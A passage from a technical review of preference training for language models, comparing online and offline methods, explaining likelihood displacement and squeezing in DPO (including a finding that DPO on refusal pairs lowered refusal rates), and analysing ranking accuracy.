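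The first test is the most informative. Feeding the online run's data to the offline method in the original order reproduces the online run exactly, so random order alone removed most of the advantage. A little shuffling did no harm. The advantage seems to depend on each pair arriving while the model would still write something similar. This is evidence that the advantage isn't fully explained by coverage, the argument in *RLHF Workflow* (2024) that a finite offline dataset misses too much of the space of possible answers. Coverage better explains the results for SFT on the better of two completions, where shuffled online data worked about as well as online training.

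The timing matters because the loss does not directly constrain completions outside the training pairs. Suppose a model has learned from A, B and C, and now mostly writes two new completions, D and E. The old pairs contain no information about which of these is better, and further training on them changes the probabilities of D and E only as a side effect. An online judge compares D with E directly. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) makes the related point that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward.

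Tang and colleagues also varied the offline pairs. Including completions from the SFT model, where training starts, helped most. Increasing the contrast between two completions that were both far from the SFT model did not help. This seems to conflict with delta learning, in which a wide quality gap between two outside models was enough. The experiments can't settle the matter because they differ in loss, model size and measure of success, among other things. The results may differ because Olmo 3 already wrote much like Qwen3 32B, since most of its SFT data came from DeepSeek R1 and another Qwen model, QwQ-32B. Measuring the probability of the outside completions under the starting model would test this. Geng and colleagues also didn't compare their pairs with fully online training, which might do better still.

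Developers can also use offline and online training one after the other. *Olmo 3* reports results for a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on offline pairs, with online reinforcement learning, and with both. The rewards in the reinforcement learning stage come from programs that check answers and from another language model's judgements.

| Training | Average over ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
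| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

These numbers come from single runs, and reinforcement learning stopped after 1,000 steps. DPO alone added 2.6 points and reinforcement learning alone added 1.8. Together they added 4.0, about 90% of the sum of the two. On tasks that reinforcement learning targeted directly, the models with and without DPO ended up about equal, but on other tasks the model with DPO usually still scored higher.

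### Labels, sampling and memory

Online training usually takes more computation, and sampling now accounts for the largest share. Olmo 3's reasoning models generated more than 10,000 tokens per answer during reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter model needed 20 machines to generate answers and 8 to train on them, and the training machines still spent 75% of their time waiting. The developers estimate that generation used about 5 times as much computation as training for this model, and about 14 times as much for the 7-billion-parameter model. The full run for the smaller model took about 15 days with their first system and 6 days with an improved one.

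Offline methods also need samples, but can generate them all at once. SLiC-HF used roughly as many samples as OpenAI's RLHF summariser, between 800,000 and a million. PPO had to generate them in batches of 512, because each update changes the model that generates the next batch. SLiC-HF's samples all came from the same SFT model, so any number of machines could generate them in parallel. Increasing the number of samples per post from 8 to 64 raised the win rate only from 86.2% to 86.4%. In the RRHF experiments, sampling took 4 to 6 hours on eight A100 GPUs and training another 4 to 6, compared with about 30 hours for the online version.

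The other main argument against PPO in 2023 was its memory use. PPO usually keeps four models loaded: the one in training, a value model that estimates how well an unfinished answer will turn out, the reward model and the reference model. If each has 7 billion parameters at two bytes apiece, the weights alone take 56 gigabytes, compared with 14 for a single model. SLiC-HF trains with one model in memory and RRHF with one or two, though RRHF needs extra memory to process all the completions of a prompt together. DPO also needs the reference model, but if the pairs are fixed, a developer can calculate the model's log-probabilities once and then unload it.

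Labels cost less than they used to. GPT-4o's judgements for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000 for 271,000 prompts, roughly 4 cents per prompt. The version with two small Qwen models avoided that expense and used only about 6% as much computation to generate the answers. Human labels can also be reused, as SLiC-HF did with judgements OpenAI had collected for other models. In online training with a reward model, people label data only once, before training starts. If people or an expensive model have to judge each new batch, labelling can become the bottleneck. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024) therefore proposes combining cheap offline pairs, which narrow the search, with fewer online comparisons.

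A common compromise is to sample from the model once, label the results and train offline on them, sometimes mixed with pairs from other models. *OffSeeker* (2026) does this for research agents, which search the web over many steps and are costly to run during training. For each task, its developers let the fine-tuned agent make several attempts, paired the two best with the two worst and kept the pairs with a clear difference in score. This gave about 21,000 pairs for DPO. Repeating the process with the improved model, as in the later rounds of RRHF, brings the data closer to what online training would use, but requires another round of sampling.

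Developers can also take several training steps on each batch of samples. Tajwar and colleagues found that PPO did about as well with eight steps per batch as with one, probably because it excludes samples that have become too unlike the current model's text. SFT on the best of several samples, which lacks this safeguard, improved with two steps per batch, but many more limited its performance by keeping the model close to its old answers.

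## Why the probability of a preferred output can fall during training

Much of what preference training adds to SFT comes from making rejected completions less probable. This can also make the preferred completions less probable, even while the loss improves. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.30 for the preferred completion and 0.10 for the rejected one. The table shows two possible results of training with DPO at β = 0.1:

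| | Preferred | Rejected | All other completions | Ratio of preferred to rejected | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.693 |
| Both fall | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 20 | 0.603 |
| Preferred rises | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.475 | 20 | 0.603 |

Both results have the same loss, because the DPO loss depends on the probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred completions only through their ratio. In the first result, the other completions gain 0.19 in total probability, and the loss does not depend on whether they are good or bad.

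Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They define it as training that lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred completions. They call it benign if the completions that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Several groups had already observed the fall and attributed it to limited model capacity, the number of training examples or the earlier SFT stage. Razin and colleagues found that none of these is necessary, since the fall also occurred in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one prompt with one-token answers.

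### How lowering one completion lowers another

Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two completions' log-probabilities, which are the directions in parameter space that raise each one fastest. A small DPO step on a single pair moves the parameters along g⁺ − g⁻, so the preferred completion's log-probability changes in proportion to

$$\langle g^{+},\, g^{+}-g^{-}\rangle = \|g^{+}\|^2 - \langle g^{+}, g^{-}\rangle$$

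The first term comes from raising the probability of the preferred completion, and the second is a side effect of lowering the probability of the rejected one. The preferred completion's probability falls when the second term is larger.

The preferred completion's probability can fall only if g⁻ is longer than g⁺ and points in a similar direction, because an inner product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. Similarity alone is not enough. If the two completions are identical, their gradients cancel and DPO changes neither probability. A fall is more likely when the model already gives the preferred completion a high probability, because g⁺ is then small.

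The probability can go to other tokens because of how a model's last layer works. The model turns the text so far into a vector, called the hidden embedding, and has another vector for each token, called its unembedding. The inner product of the two is the token's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never". This also raises the score of any other token whose unembedding points partly in that direction.

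Suppose the unembeddings have only two coordinates, one for agreement and one for emphasis. A step along the difference, (0.5, −1), then has these effects:

| Token | Unembedding | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Never | (−1.5, 1) | −1.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Yes | (1, 0) | +0.5 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Training has raised the ratio of the probability of "No" to that of "Never" from three to ten, as the loss requires. But "Never" is the stronger denial, so moving the model away from it also moves the model toward agreement, and "Yes" gains the most probability.

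Real unembeddings have thousands of coordinates, but Razin and colleagues found the same geometry in them. In all six token pairs they measured, most of the difference between the two unembeddings was perpendicular to the preferred token's unembedding. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the perpendicular part had length 3.14 and the parallel part 0.16. Training also changes the unembeddings, which raises the preferred token's probability. That probability therefore falls only if the movement of the hidden embedding lowers it by more.

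### A similarity score for longer completions

A longer completion has a hidden embedding at every position. Let H⁺ be the sum of these vectors for the preferred completion and H⁻ the sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H^{+}, H^{-}\rangle - \|H^{+}\|^2$$

The CHES score has the same form as the gradient formula with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts a fall in the preferred completion's probability. If H⁺ is (2, 1) and H⁻ is (3, 1), the score is 7 − 5 = 2. If H⁻ is instead (0, 2), the score is 2 − 5 = −3. The exact expression multiplies each pair of positions by a coefficient that depends on the model's predictions at those positions. CHES sets all the coefficients to one, which is a rough simplification, since only about 69% of them were positive on average.

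Razin and colleagues tested the CHES score on two general preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked the pairs by score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each set. On UltraFeedback, the higher the score, the more the preferred completions' log-probability fell, without exception. It rose on the sets with the lowest scores. Two simpler measures of similarity, the edit distance between the two texts and the similarity of their final hidden embeddings, did not predict the fall.

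Differences in completion length may explain some of this accuracy. Hidden embeddings of different texts almost always have a positive inner product, so a longer rejected completion tends to raise the score. High-scoring pairs often had longer rejected completions, and low-scoring pairs often had longer preferred ones. A length-normalised version of the score averages the hidden embeddings instead of summing them, but Razin and colleagues used it only in a later experiment on refusals.

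Training on other pairs can make the fall larger. Suppose the preferred answer to one prompt is "Sure", while "Yes" is preferred to "No" for many other prompts. Training on those prompts tends to raise the probability of "Yes" for all prompts, partly by lowering the probability of "Sure", even though none of the labels contradict each other.

### Experiments with one-token answers

In the simplest experiments, Razin and colleagues asked models whether they would say a given statement. They first fine-tuned each model on one-word answers, then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt. They repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of answers and kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step.

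| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall in the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" and its variants, a variant of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of "No", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
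| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of "Sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

A variant is the same word with different capitalization or a space in front, which the model treats as a separate token. Shifting probability to variants is harmless. But when the preferred and rejected answers had similar meanings, some of the probability shifted to answers with the opposite meaning.

The table shows the largest fall between any two steps of a run. Most of the harmful shifts did not last. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.40 on average in the first 5 steps, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most in all eight runs. By step 25, the token " no", with a leading space, had gained 0.90. By step 100, " no" and " No" had together gained 0.84. With IPO instead of DPO, "Yes" gained 0.50 by step 25 before " no" overtook it.

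In Llama-3-8B, the harmful shifts were also less consistent. "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were each among the tokens that gained most at step 5 in only one of five runs. By step 100, "Sure" had gained 0.86 over its starting value. The fall in "Sure" shown in the table was therefore temporary, and the run as a whole did not meet the definition of displacement.

Without the SFT stage, the probability of preferred outputs could still fall. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", however, the largest fall was smaller, from 0.98 to 0.85, and only a variant of "No" gained noticeable probability. These experiments show that training on a single pair can start a shift toward the opposite answer, but they are weaker evidence that the shift persists with longer training.

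### A model that stopped refusing

The shift did more damage when Razin and colleagues trained chat models to refuse unsafe requests. They used about 370 training prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a safe model should refuse. Each model wrote two answers per prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal, and a reward model chose between answers of the same type. The starting models already refused most requests, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of prompts.

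One pass of DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on these prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on prompts the models had not been trained on. After training, the models complied with some requests that they had first answered with two refusals. No part of the training rewarded helpful answers, so a trade of safety for helpfulness does not explain the drop.

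The fall in the refusal rate came from pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals. These pairs tended to have higher length-normalised CHES scores than pairs with one of each. Training on only the pairs with two refusals, or only the pairs with two non-refusals, lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on all the data. Choosing the preferred answer at random in these pairs gave similar results, so poor judgement by the reward model did not cause the fall. If two refusals differ only in wording, lowering the probability of one lowers the probability of refusals in general.

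How far the probability falls probably depends on the training settings. For these runs, Razin and colleagues chose the largest learning rate at which the loss still decreased, 50 times the rate in their one-token experiments. With a lower rate, the probability might have fallen less.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a different explanation. They study how a training step on one example changes the model's predictions on another, and split the change into three factors:

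$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u)$$

Here η is the learning rate, x_u is the training example and x_o is the observed example. G is the direction in which the loss pushes the scores on the training example. K measures how strongly a change on one example carries over to the other, and A accounts for the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. For instance, training a network to recognise a handwritten 4 also makes it more likely to read a 9 as a 4, because the two look alike.

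Ren and Sutherland examine what happens when DPO's loss pushes down an answer that is already improbable. Lowering the log-probability of a rejected token raises each other token's score in proportion to its own current probability. The most probable token therefore gains the most, and the others can lose probability even though their scores rise. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the model's probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens and the rejected token is improbable.

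The middle column below shows one such step, with a step size of 1. The last column adds DPO's equally strong upward push on the preferred token.

| Token | Before | Rejected token pushed down | Preferred token also pushed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Preferred | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Rejected | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Squeezing alone lowers the preferred token's probability from 0.15 to 0.09, but the full DPO step raises it to 0.33. Razin and colleagues prove that the full step always raises this probability in the setting that Ren and Sutherland analyse mathematically, where answers are one token long and the hidden embedding is fixed. Squeezing by itself therefore does not explain displacement.

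The proof does not rule out the squeezing effect in real completions. After the first token where two completions differ, each later position has a prefix that belongs to only one of them. The downward push at a position in the rejected completion then has no matching upward push for the same prefix, so the two no longer cancel exactly. Ren and Sutherland also note that real models are more complicated than their example, because the effects of the two completions carry over differently.

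The squeezing account explains several observations about DPO. All the tracked answers became less probable during training, including rewordings of the preferred and rejected completions. Squeezing would move that probability to the output that was already most probable under the model, which may be why some models repeat phrases after DPO. The fall was also larger after a longer SFT stage, when the model's probabilities are more concentrated. Another reason, from the gradient formula, is that more SFT makes the preferred completion's gradient smaller.

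### Where the two accounts disagree

Ren and Sutherland's squeezing account agrees only in part with the similarity account of Razin and colleagues, although Ren and Sutherland write that the two sets of conclusions align well. Both accounts trace the fall in the preferred completion's probability to the downward push on the rejected completion. In the squeezing account, the fall is worst when the rejected completion is one the model would rarely write, and the probability goes to the output that was already most likely. In the similarity account, the fall is worst when the two completions have similar hidden embeddings, and the probability can go to an answer that was not likely before.

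The refusal experiment favours similarity over squeezing as the explanation. The model generated both answers in each pair, so the rejected ones were not unusually improbable, yet the preferred refusals became less probable. A second dataset paired human-labelled refusals with non-refusals from many other models. Squeezing should be worse on such off-policy data, but the preferred refusals became more probable. The learning rate for the second dataset was only a fifth as high, which may account for some of the difference.

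Later work mostly builds on the squeezing account. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same phenomenon. It argues that lowering the probability of rejected answers makes errors grow fastest in directions where the loss curves most sharply, and proposes an optimiser that favours flatter regions. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) studies models that handle both images and text. It attributes the effect to rejected answers that already have very low probability, because DPO doesn't weaken their gradient enough. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method that compares each sampled answer with the average of its group.

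### When a fall does no harm

A long answer can have many good wordings, but a preference dataset contains only one or two of them. A model that learns to give better answers in its own words may well give the dataset's wording a lower probability. This is especially likely when another model wrote the preferred completions.

*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that the fall can be mostly harmless. It compares ordinary DPO with a modified loss that keeps preferred completions more probable. On preferred completions held out from training, perplexity was 19.0 after DPO and 4.5 after the modified version, so the typical token had a probability of about 5% and 22% respectively. Despite this gap, the two methods did about equally well on MT-Bench, a test of conversation in which GPT-4o gives scores out of ten. Llama 3 8B scored 6.51 with DPO and 6.44 with the modified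 loss, and Qwen 2 7B scored 6.88 with both. Both methods improved on the SFT models, which scored 5.64 and 5.88.

Razin and colleagues likewise accept that displacement is often benign in general instruction following. They expect more harm in mathematics, where few answers are correct, so almost any probability that a correct answer loses goes to wrong ones. Several groups had found that DPO lowered mathematics scores, but it raised them for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. Displacement is also risky when the preferred output is a refusal, because the alternative is often the answer that the developer wants to prevent.

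### Changing the loss

BRIO and SLiC already added likelihood terms to their ranking losses, and similar terms can limit displacement in DPO. The table shows several such losses for the opening example, all with β = 0.1. A lower loss means training favours that result.

| Loss | Preferred falls to 0.20, rejected to 0.01 | Preferred rises to 0.50, rejected falls to 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.603 | 0.603 |
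| DPO plus an SFT term with weight 0.1 | 0.764 | 0.672 |
| DPOP, with six times the weight on a preferred completion that has fallen | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 0.608 | 0.606 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 | 0.657 | 0.635 |

An SFT term, which adds token-level likelihood on the preferred completion with weight λ, contributes λ‖g⁺‖² to the change in that completion's log-probability. This contribution is never negative, so it always pushes the preferred completion up. At β = 0.1, DPO's upward push starts with a weight of 0.05. In the formula, a λ of 0.1, which Razin and colleagues used for Llama, therefore triples the upward push and leaves the side effect of lowering the rejected completion unchanged.

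How much the likelihood term harms performance depends on its weight, λ. A large likelihood term sharply lowered ORPO's win rate in experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues, and a small weight worked best for DPO in another study. A large weight can therefore keep the preferred output's probability from falling but also remove much of the benefit of preference training.

In 2024, Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-positive (DPOP), which gives the preferred completion extra weight only while its log-probability is below its starting value. During that time, an equal fall in the log-probabilities of both completions increases the loss. An SFT term still applies above the starting value, so DPOP should interfere less with pairs that are already improving.

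**DPO-Shift.** Yang and colleagues instead reduce the weight on the rejected completion, multiplying its log-ratio by a number f slightly below 1:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)} - f\,\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right)$$

DPO's loss depends on the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected completions, so it stays the same if both fall by 10. If the rejected completion's term is multiplied by a factor f = 0.95, the same fall shrinks the difference by 0.5, and the loss rises. With f = 1.05, the difference grows by 0.5, so training rewards the model for making both completions less probable. When Yang and colleagues tried f = 1.05, the model soon wrote unreadable text.

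Yang and colleagues prove that, for one training step, a smaller f helps the preferred completion whenever the two gradients point in similar directions. This was true of 71.4% of the UltraFeedback pairs they checked. But for 81.7% of pairs, a smaller f also reduced how much the preferred completion gained over the rejected one.

MT-Bench scores reflect this trade-off:

| Loss | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
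|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |

At f = 0.5, much of the improvement over SFT disappears. Values near 1 do little harm but do not reliably help. Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings, including some that changed f during training, and beat DPO with 7 of them on Llama and 3 on Qwen. The best result on Qwen, 7.04, came from a schedule that raised f from 0.95 to 1. With 16 settings, some would probably have beaten DPO by chance.

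In direct comparisons, DPO-Shift consistently beat DPO when f was close to 1. But the judge saw the dataset's reference answer and had instructions to consider how close each response was to it. This favours a method designed to keep such answers probable, so the win rates are weak evidence that its responses are better in general.

**SLIME.** Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, drop the reference model and combine three terms. One is ordinary likelihood on the preferred completion. Another keeps the tokens of the rejected completion from becoming too improbable, since a rejected answer may still contain correct grammar and sound reasoning. For a rejected token with probability p, this penalty is

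$$0.1\,\big[\log\big(1+e^{-\log p - 1.25}\big)\big]^{2.5}$$

It is about 0.01 at a probability of 0.5, 0.2 at 0.1 and 2.1 at 0.01. The remaining term is a hinge on the difference between the outputs' average log-probabilities per token. This term weakens as the preferred output's lead passes 1 and reaches zero at 1.5.

Afanasyev and Iov trained three small models on UltraFeedback. Each cell gives the MT-Bench score, followed by the Arena-Hard win rate against a chat version of Gemma 3 4B:

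| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.56 / 7.5% | 5.40 / 32.1% | 4.71 / 7.6% |
| DPO | 4.92 / 11.1% | 5.30 / 39.0% | 5.15 / 11.8% |
| SimPO | 4.22 / 7.6% | 5.72 / 25.8% | 5.03 / 0.7% |
| SLIME | 5.49 / 9.7% | 5.93 / 39.8% | 6.15 / 13.1% |

SLIME beat DPO on MT-Bench by 0.6 to 1.0 points. On Arena-Hard their scores differed by 0.8 to 1.4 points, with an uncertainty of about 1 to 2 points on each score. SLIME therefore doesn't clearly lower the win rate, but it doesn't raise it much either. Afanasyev and Iov attribute SimPO's collapse on Gemma to the lack of an anchor, but poor settings could also explain it. They used a margin of 0.2 for every model, well below what Meng and colleagues recommend.

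Removing the likelihood term lowered Gemma's MT-Bench score the most, from 6.15 to 5.21. Removing the penalty on improbable rejected tokens lowered it to 5.74, but keeping the penalty and changing its exponent from 2.5 to 3 lowered it even further, to 5.66, so the penalty's benefit is less certain. Unlike the DPO-Shift experiments, these runs were compared only on output quality, not on the probability of the preferred completions. The better scores could therefore have a cause other than less displacement.

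### Removing similar pairs

Razin and colleagues changed the data instead of the loss. In the refusal experiment, they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores and trained with ordinary DPO. Refusal rates rose instead of falling. Adding an SFT term and training on the full dataset also prevented the fall, but it raised refusals less than filtering did, even though they had chosen the term's weight to maximise the refusal rate on the training prompts.

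The composition of the pairs suggests that filtering worked better because it mostly keeps pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, so the answers differ in what the developer wants the model to learn. Adding an SFT term leaves the other pairs in the data. If both answers are refusals, the loss still pushes down the probability of one of them. If neither is a refusal, the SFT term raises the probability of a harmful answer, because it applies to whichever answer the reward model preferred.

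Filtering also shortened the training. Five percent of the data is about 18 pairs, which fit into a single batch of 32, so one pass takes one update instead of about 12. Fewer updates could explain why refusals did not fall, but not as easily why they rose. Training on a random 5% of the pairs would separate the effect of fewer updates from the effect of which pairs were kept. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

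Razin and colleagues measured only refusals, so it is unknown how much filtering lowers the general win rate. They leave open whether it would help in ordinary instruction following, where displacement is often benign and discarding most of the pairs could lose useful comparisons. Computing CHES scores takes one pass of the model over the dataset, without any training. For refusals, a developer could get much of the same effect by keeping only pairs in which exactly one answer is a refusal. CHES is more useful when the completions have no labels to filter by.

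## Whether trained models rank outputs as the data do

A preferred completion that loses probability during training can still overtake the rejected one if the rejected one loses more. Ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the model gives the preferred completion the higher probability. BART reached only 54.8% on summaries after likelihood training. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) tested open chat models trained on comparisons and found that most were also below 60%.

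### Accuracy before and after preference training

Chen and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples from each of several public datasets and calculated accuracy both from the average log-probability per token and from the sum. The table compares Zephyr 7B, before and after DPO, with GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. Each cell gives accuracy by average, then by sum.

| Dataset | Zephyr after SFT | Zephyr after DPO | GPT-2 |
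|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 54.5% / 41.5% | 54.3% / 42.1% | 50.2% / 40.2% |
| Anthropic dialogue, test set | 49.5% / 46.2% | 50.9% / 46.5% | 49.9% / 46.0% |
| Stanford Human Preferences (Reddit), test set | 43.9% / 23.5% | 42.5% / 23.4% | 40.6% / 23.9% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | 94.3% / 78.9% | 95.1% / 79.6% | 81.5% / 65.9% |
| UltraFeedback, all four completions in order | 2.7% / 1.5% | 3.5% / 1.8% | 2.1% / 1.4% |

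DPO changed Zephyr's ranking accuracy by less than two points on every dataset, including UltraFeedback, which its developers used for DPO. Random guessing would put all four completions for an UltraFeedback prompt in order 4.2% of the time. The high scores on Synthetic Instruct probably reflect easy pairs, since even GPT-2 ranks most of them correctly. Meng and colleagues found much the same with their own DPO models, whose average log-probabilities put only about half of the training pairs in the right order.

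Accuracies based on summed log-probabilities seem to depend mostly on length, since preferred completions are usually longer. On the Reddit data, 14 models, including ones as different as GPT-2 and Llama 2 Chat, all scored between 23% and 25%, so the figure is of little use for judging any of them. Averaging over tokens removes most of this effect, but Chen and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to sample from length-normalised probabilities, so a ranking by average does not directly describe what a model writes.

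### The order a perfectly trained model would have

A low accuracy is a failure of training only if perfect training would give a higher one. Suppose a share α of judges prefers y⁺ to y⁻. If the judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, the optimum of both DPO and RLHF satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi^*(y^{-}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

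As in the earlier example with A and C, the ideal model multiplies the reference model's ratio by the judges' odds raised to the power 1/β. If the judges are evenly split, the odds are 1, so the ideal model keeps the reference model's order.

Perfect training adds (1/β) log(α/(1 − α)) to the preferred completion's lead in log-likelihood, where α is the share of judges who prefer it. For example, suppose β = 0.1 and the rejected completion's log-likelihood under the reference model is 20 higher. If 75% of judges prefer the other completion, training adds 11, and that completion still trails by 9. If 90% do, training adds 22, and it leads by 2. The order of this pair changes only when more than 88% of judges agree, so even perfect training leaves some pairs in the wrong order.

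Haldar and colleagues similarly prove that, for ranked lists, a small enough β overcomes any finite bias in the reference model. In this example, with 75% agreement, β would have to be below 0.055. But lowering β also weakens the penalty that keeps the model close to fluent text.

Chen and colleagues used the formula to estimate the accuracy that perfect training would give on AlpacaFarm, where four people had judged each pair. They didn't know β for every model, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10. The table gives the lowest, median and highest results.

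| Model | Observed, by sum | Ideal, by sum | Observed, by average | Ideal, by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 90 / 99 / 100% | 54% | 86 / 98 / 100% |
| Tülu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 91 / 99 / 100% | 53% | 87 / 97 / 100% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 67 / 93 / 100% | 54% | 73 / 73 / 97% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 91 / 99 / 100% | 53% | 87 / 97 / 100% |

The gap between the observed accuracy and the median ideal is 19 to 59 points, but its size depends on some generous assumptions. Chen and colleagues used odds of about 1,000 to 1 when all four judges agreed. If only 90% of people preferred a completion, the true odds would be 9 to 1, yet all four judges would still prefer it about two thirds of the time. At β = 0.1, odds of 1,000 to 1 add 69 to the lead, while odds of 9 to 1 add 22.

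The ideal figures by sum are also hard to reconcile with the formula. A larger β can only lower the ideal accuracy, so the lowest figure must come from β = 10. At that value, a unanimous vote only doubles the probability ratio, and a vote of three to one raises it by 12%. For accuracy to rise from about 42% to 90%, nearly half of all pairs would have to be wrong by less than a factor of two. Paragraphs usually differ in probability by far more than that. At β = 0.1, a common setting, a high ideal accuracy is plausible because a unanimous vote can overcome a large deficit. A substantial gap therefore probably exists, but a figure such as 57 points for Zephyr is not reliable.

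### Why DPO seldom reverses a wrong order

The DPO loss depends on how far a pair has moved since training began, and the order depends on where the pair ends up. The table shows this for β = 0.1, where a lead is the preferred completion's log-probability minus the rejected one's:

| Lead in the reference model | Gain from training | DPO loss | Final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0 | 0.69 | −20 |
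| −20 | 15 | 0.20 | −5 |
| −20 | 20 | 0.13 | 0 |
| +20 | −15 | 1.70 | +5 |

After a gain of 15, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.20, but the rejected completion is still about 150 times as probable as the preferred one. In the last row, training has made the preferred completion less probable relative to the rejected one, and the loss is 1.70, but the preferred completion is still more probable.

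Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference model favours the rejected completion by c in log-probability, the trained model ranks the pair correctly exactly when the pair's loss is at most −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1, that threshold is 0.13 for c = 20, 0.007 for c = 50, and 0.00005 for c = 100. A smaller β raises the threshold, but training must still shift the log-probability difference by c towards the preferred completion.

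To measure how often training changes the order in which a model ranks two responses, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, three times each. They tracked 1,000 training pairs in each run. The loss fell steadily, mostly by widening the gap between responses that were already in the right order. When the Pythia model's validation loss was lowest, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it had initially ranked in the wrong order. Accuracy rose substantially only much later, when the model was overfitting.

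Some of the uncorrected pairs would need a large change in log-probability to be ranked correctly. In one, a user says they will check a VPN provider's reviews. The preferred reply is a long paragraph of advice about choosing a VPN, and the rejected reply is "You're welcome." The reference model favoured the short reply by 458 in log-probability. After DPO, the loss on this pair averaged 3.05, up from 0.69 at the start, so training had tended to widen the gap. In general, the hardest pairs had much longer completions than the easy ones.

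Besides the reference model, another obstacle is that the same parameters have to fit every pair. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three completions whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single parameter θ, and the completions' probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. Raising the first completion above the third therefore lowers the second, the best of the three. With 50 comparisons between the first and third and only five of each other pair, DPO gives probabilities of 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32. The best completion is then the least likely, and the average reward is 0.90, below the 1.0 that equal probabilities would give. With ten comparisons of each pair, the best completion gets a probability of 0.48 and the average reward is 1.17. This is an extreme case, because no value of θ gives the full correct order, but it shows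 that the number of comparisons per pair can determine which completion is most likely. The ideal-policy formula doesn't capture this effect because it assumes the model can represent any distribution.

### Three measures of success

Researchers have used three different measures to judge whether preference training worked:

| Measure | What it compares | Whose text |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | The trained model's probabilities for two completions | A fixed dataset |
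| Log-ratio accuracy | How much each completion's log-probability has changed relative to the reference model | A fixed dataset |
| Win rate | A judge's preference between two completions | The trained model's own, and a baseline's |

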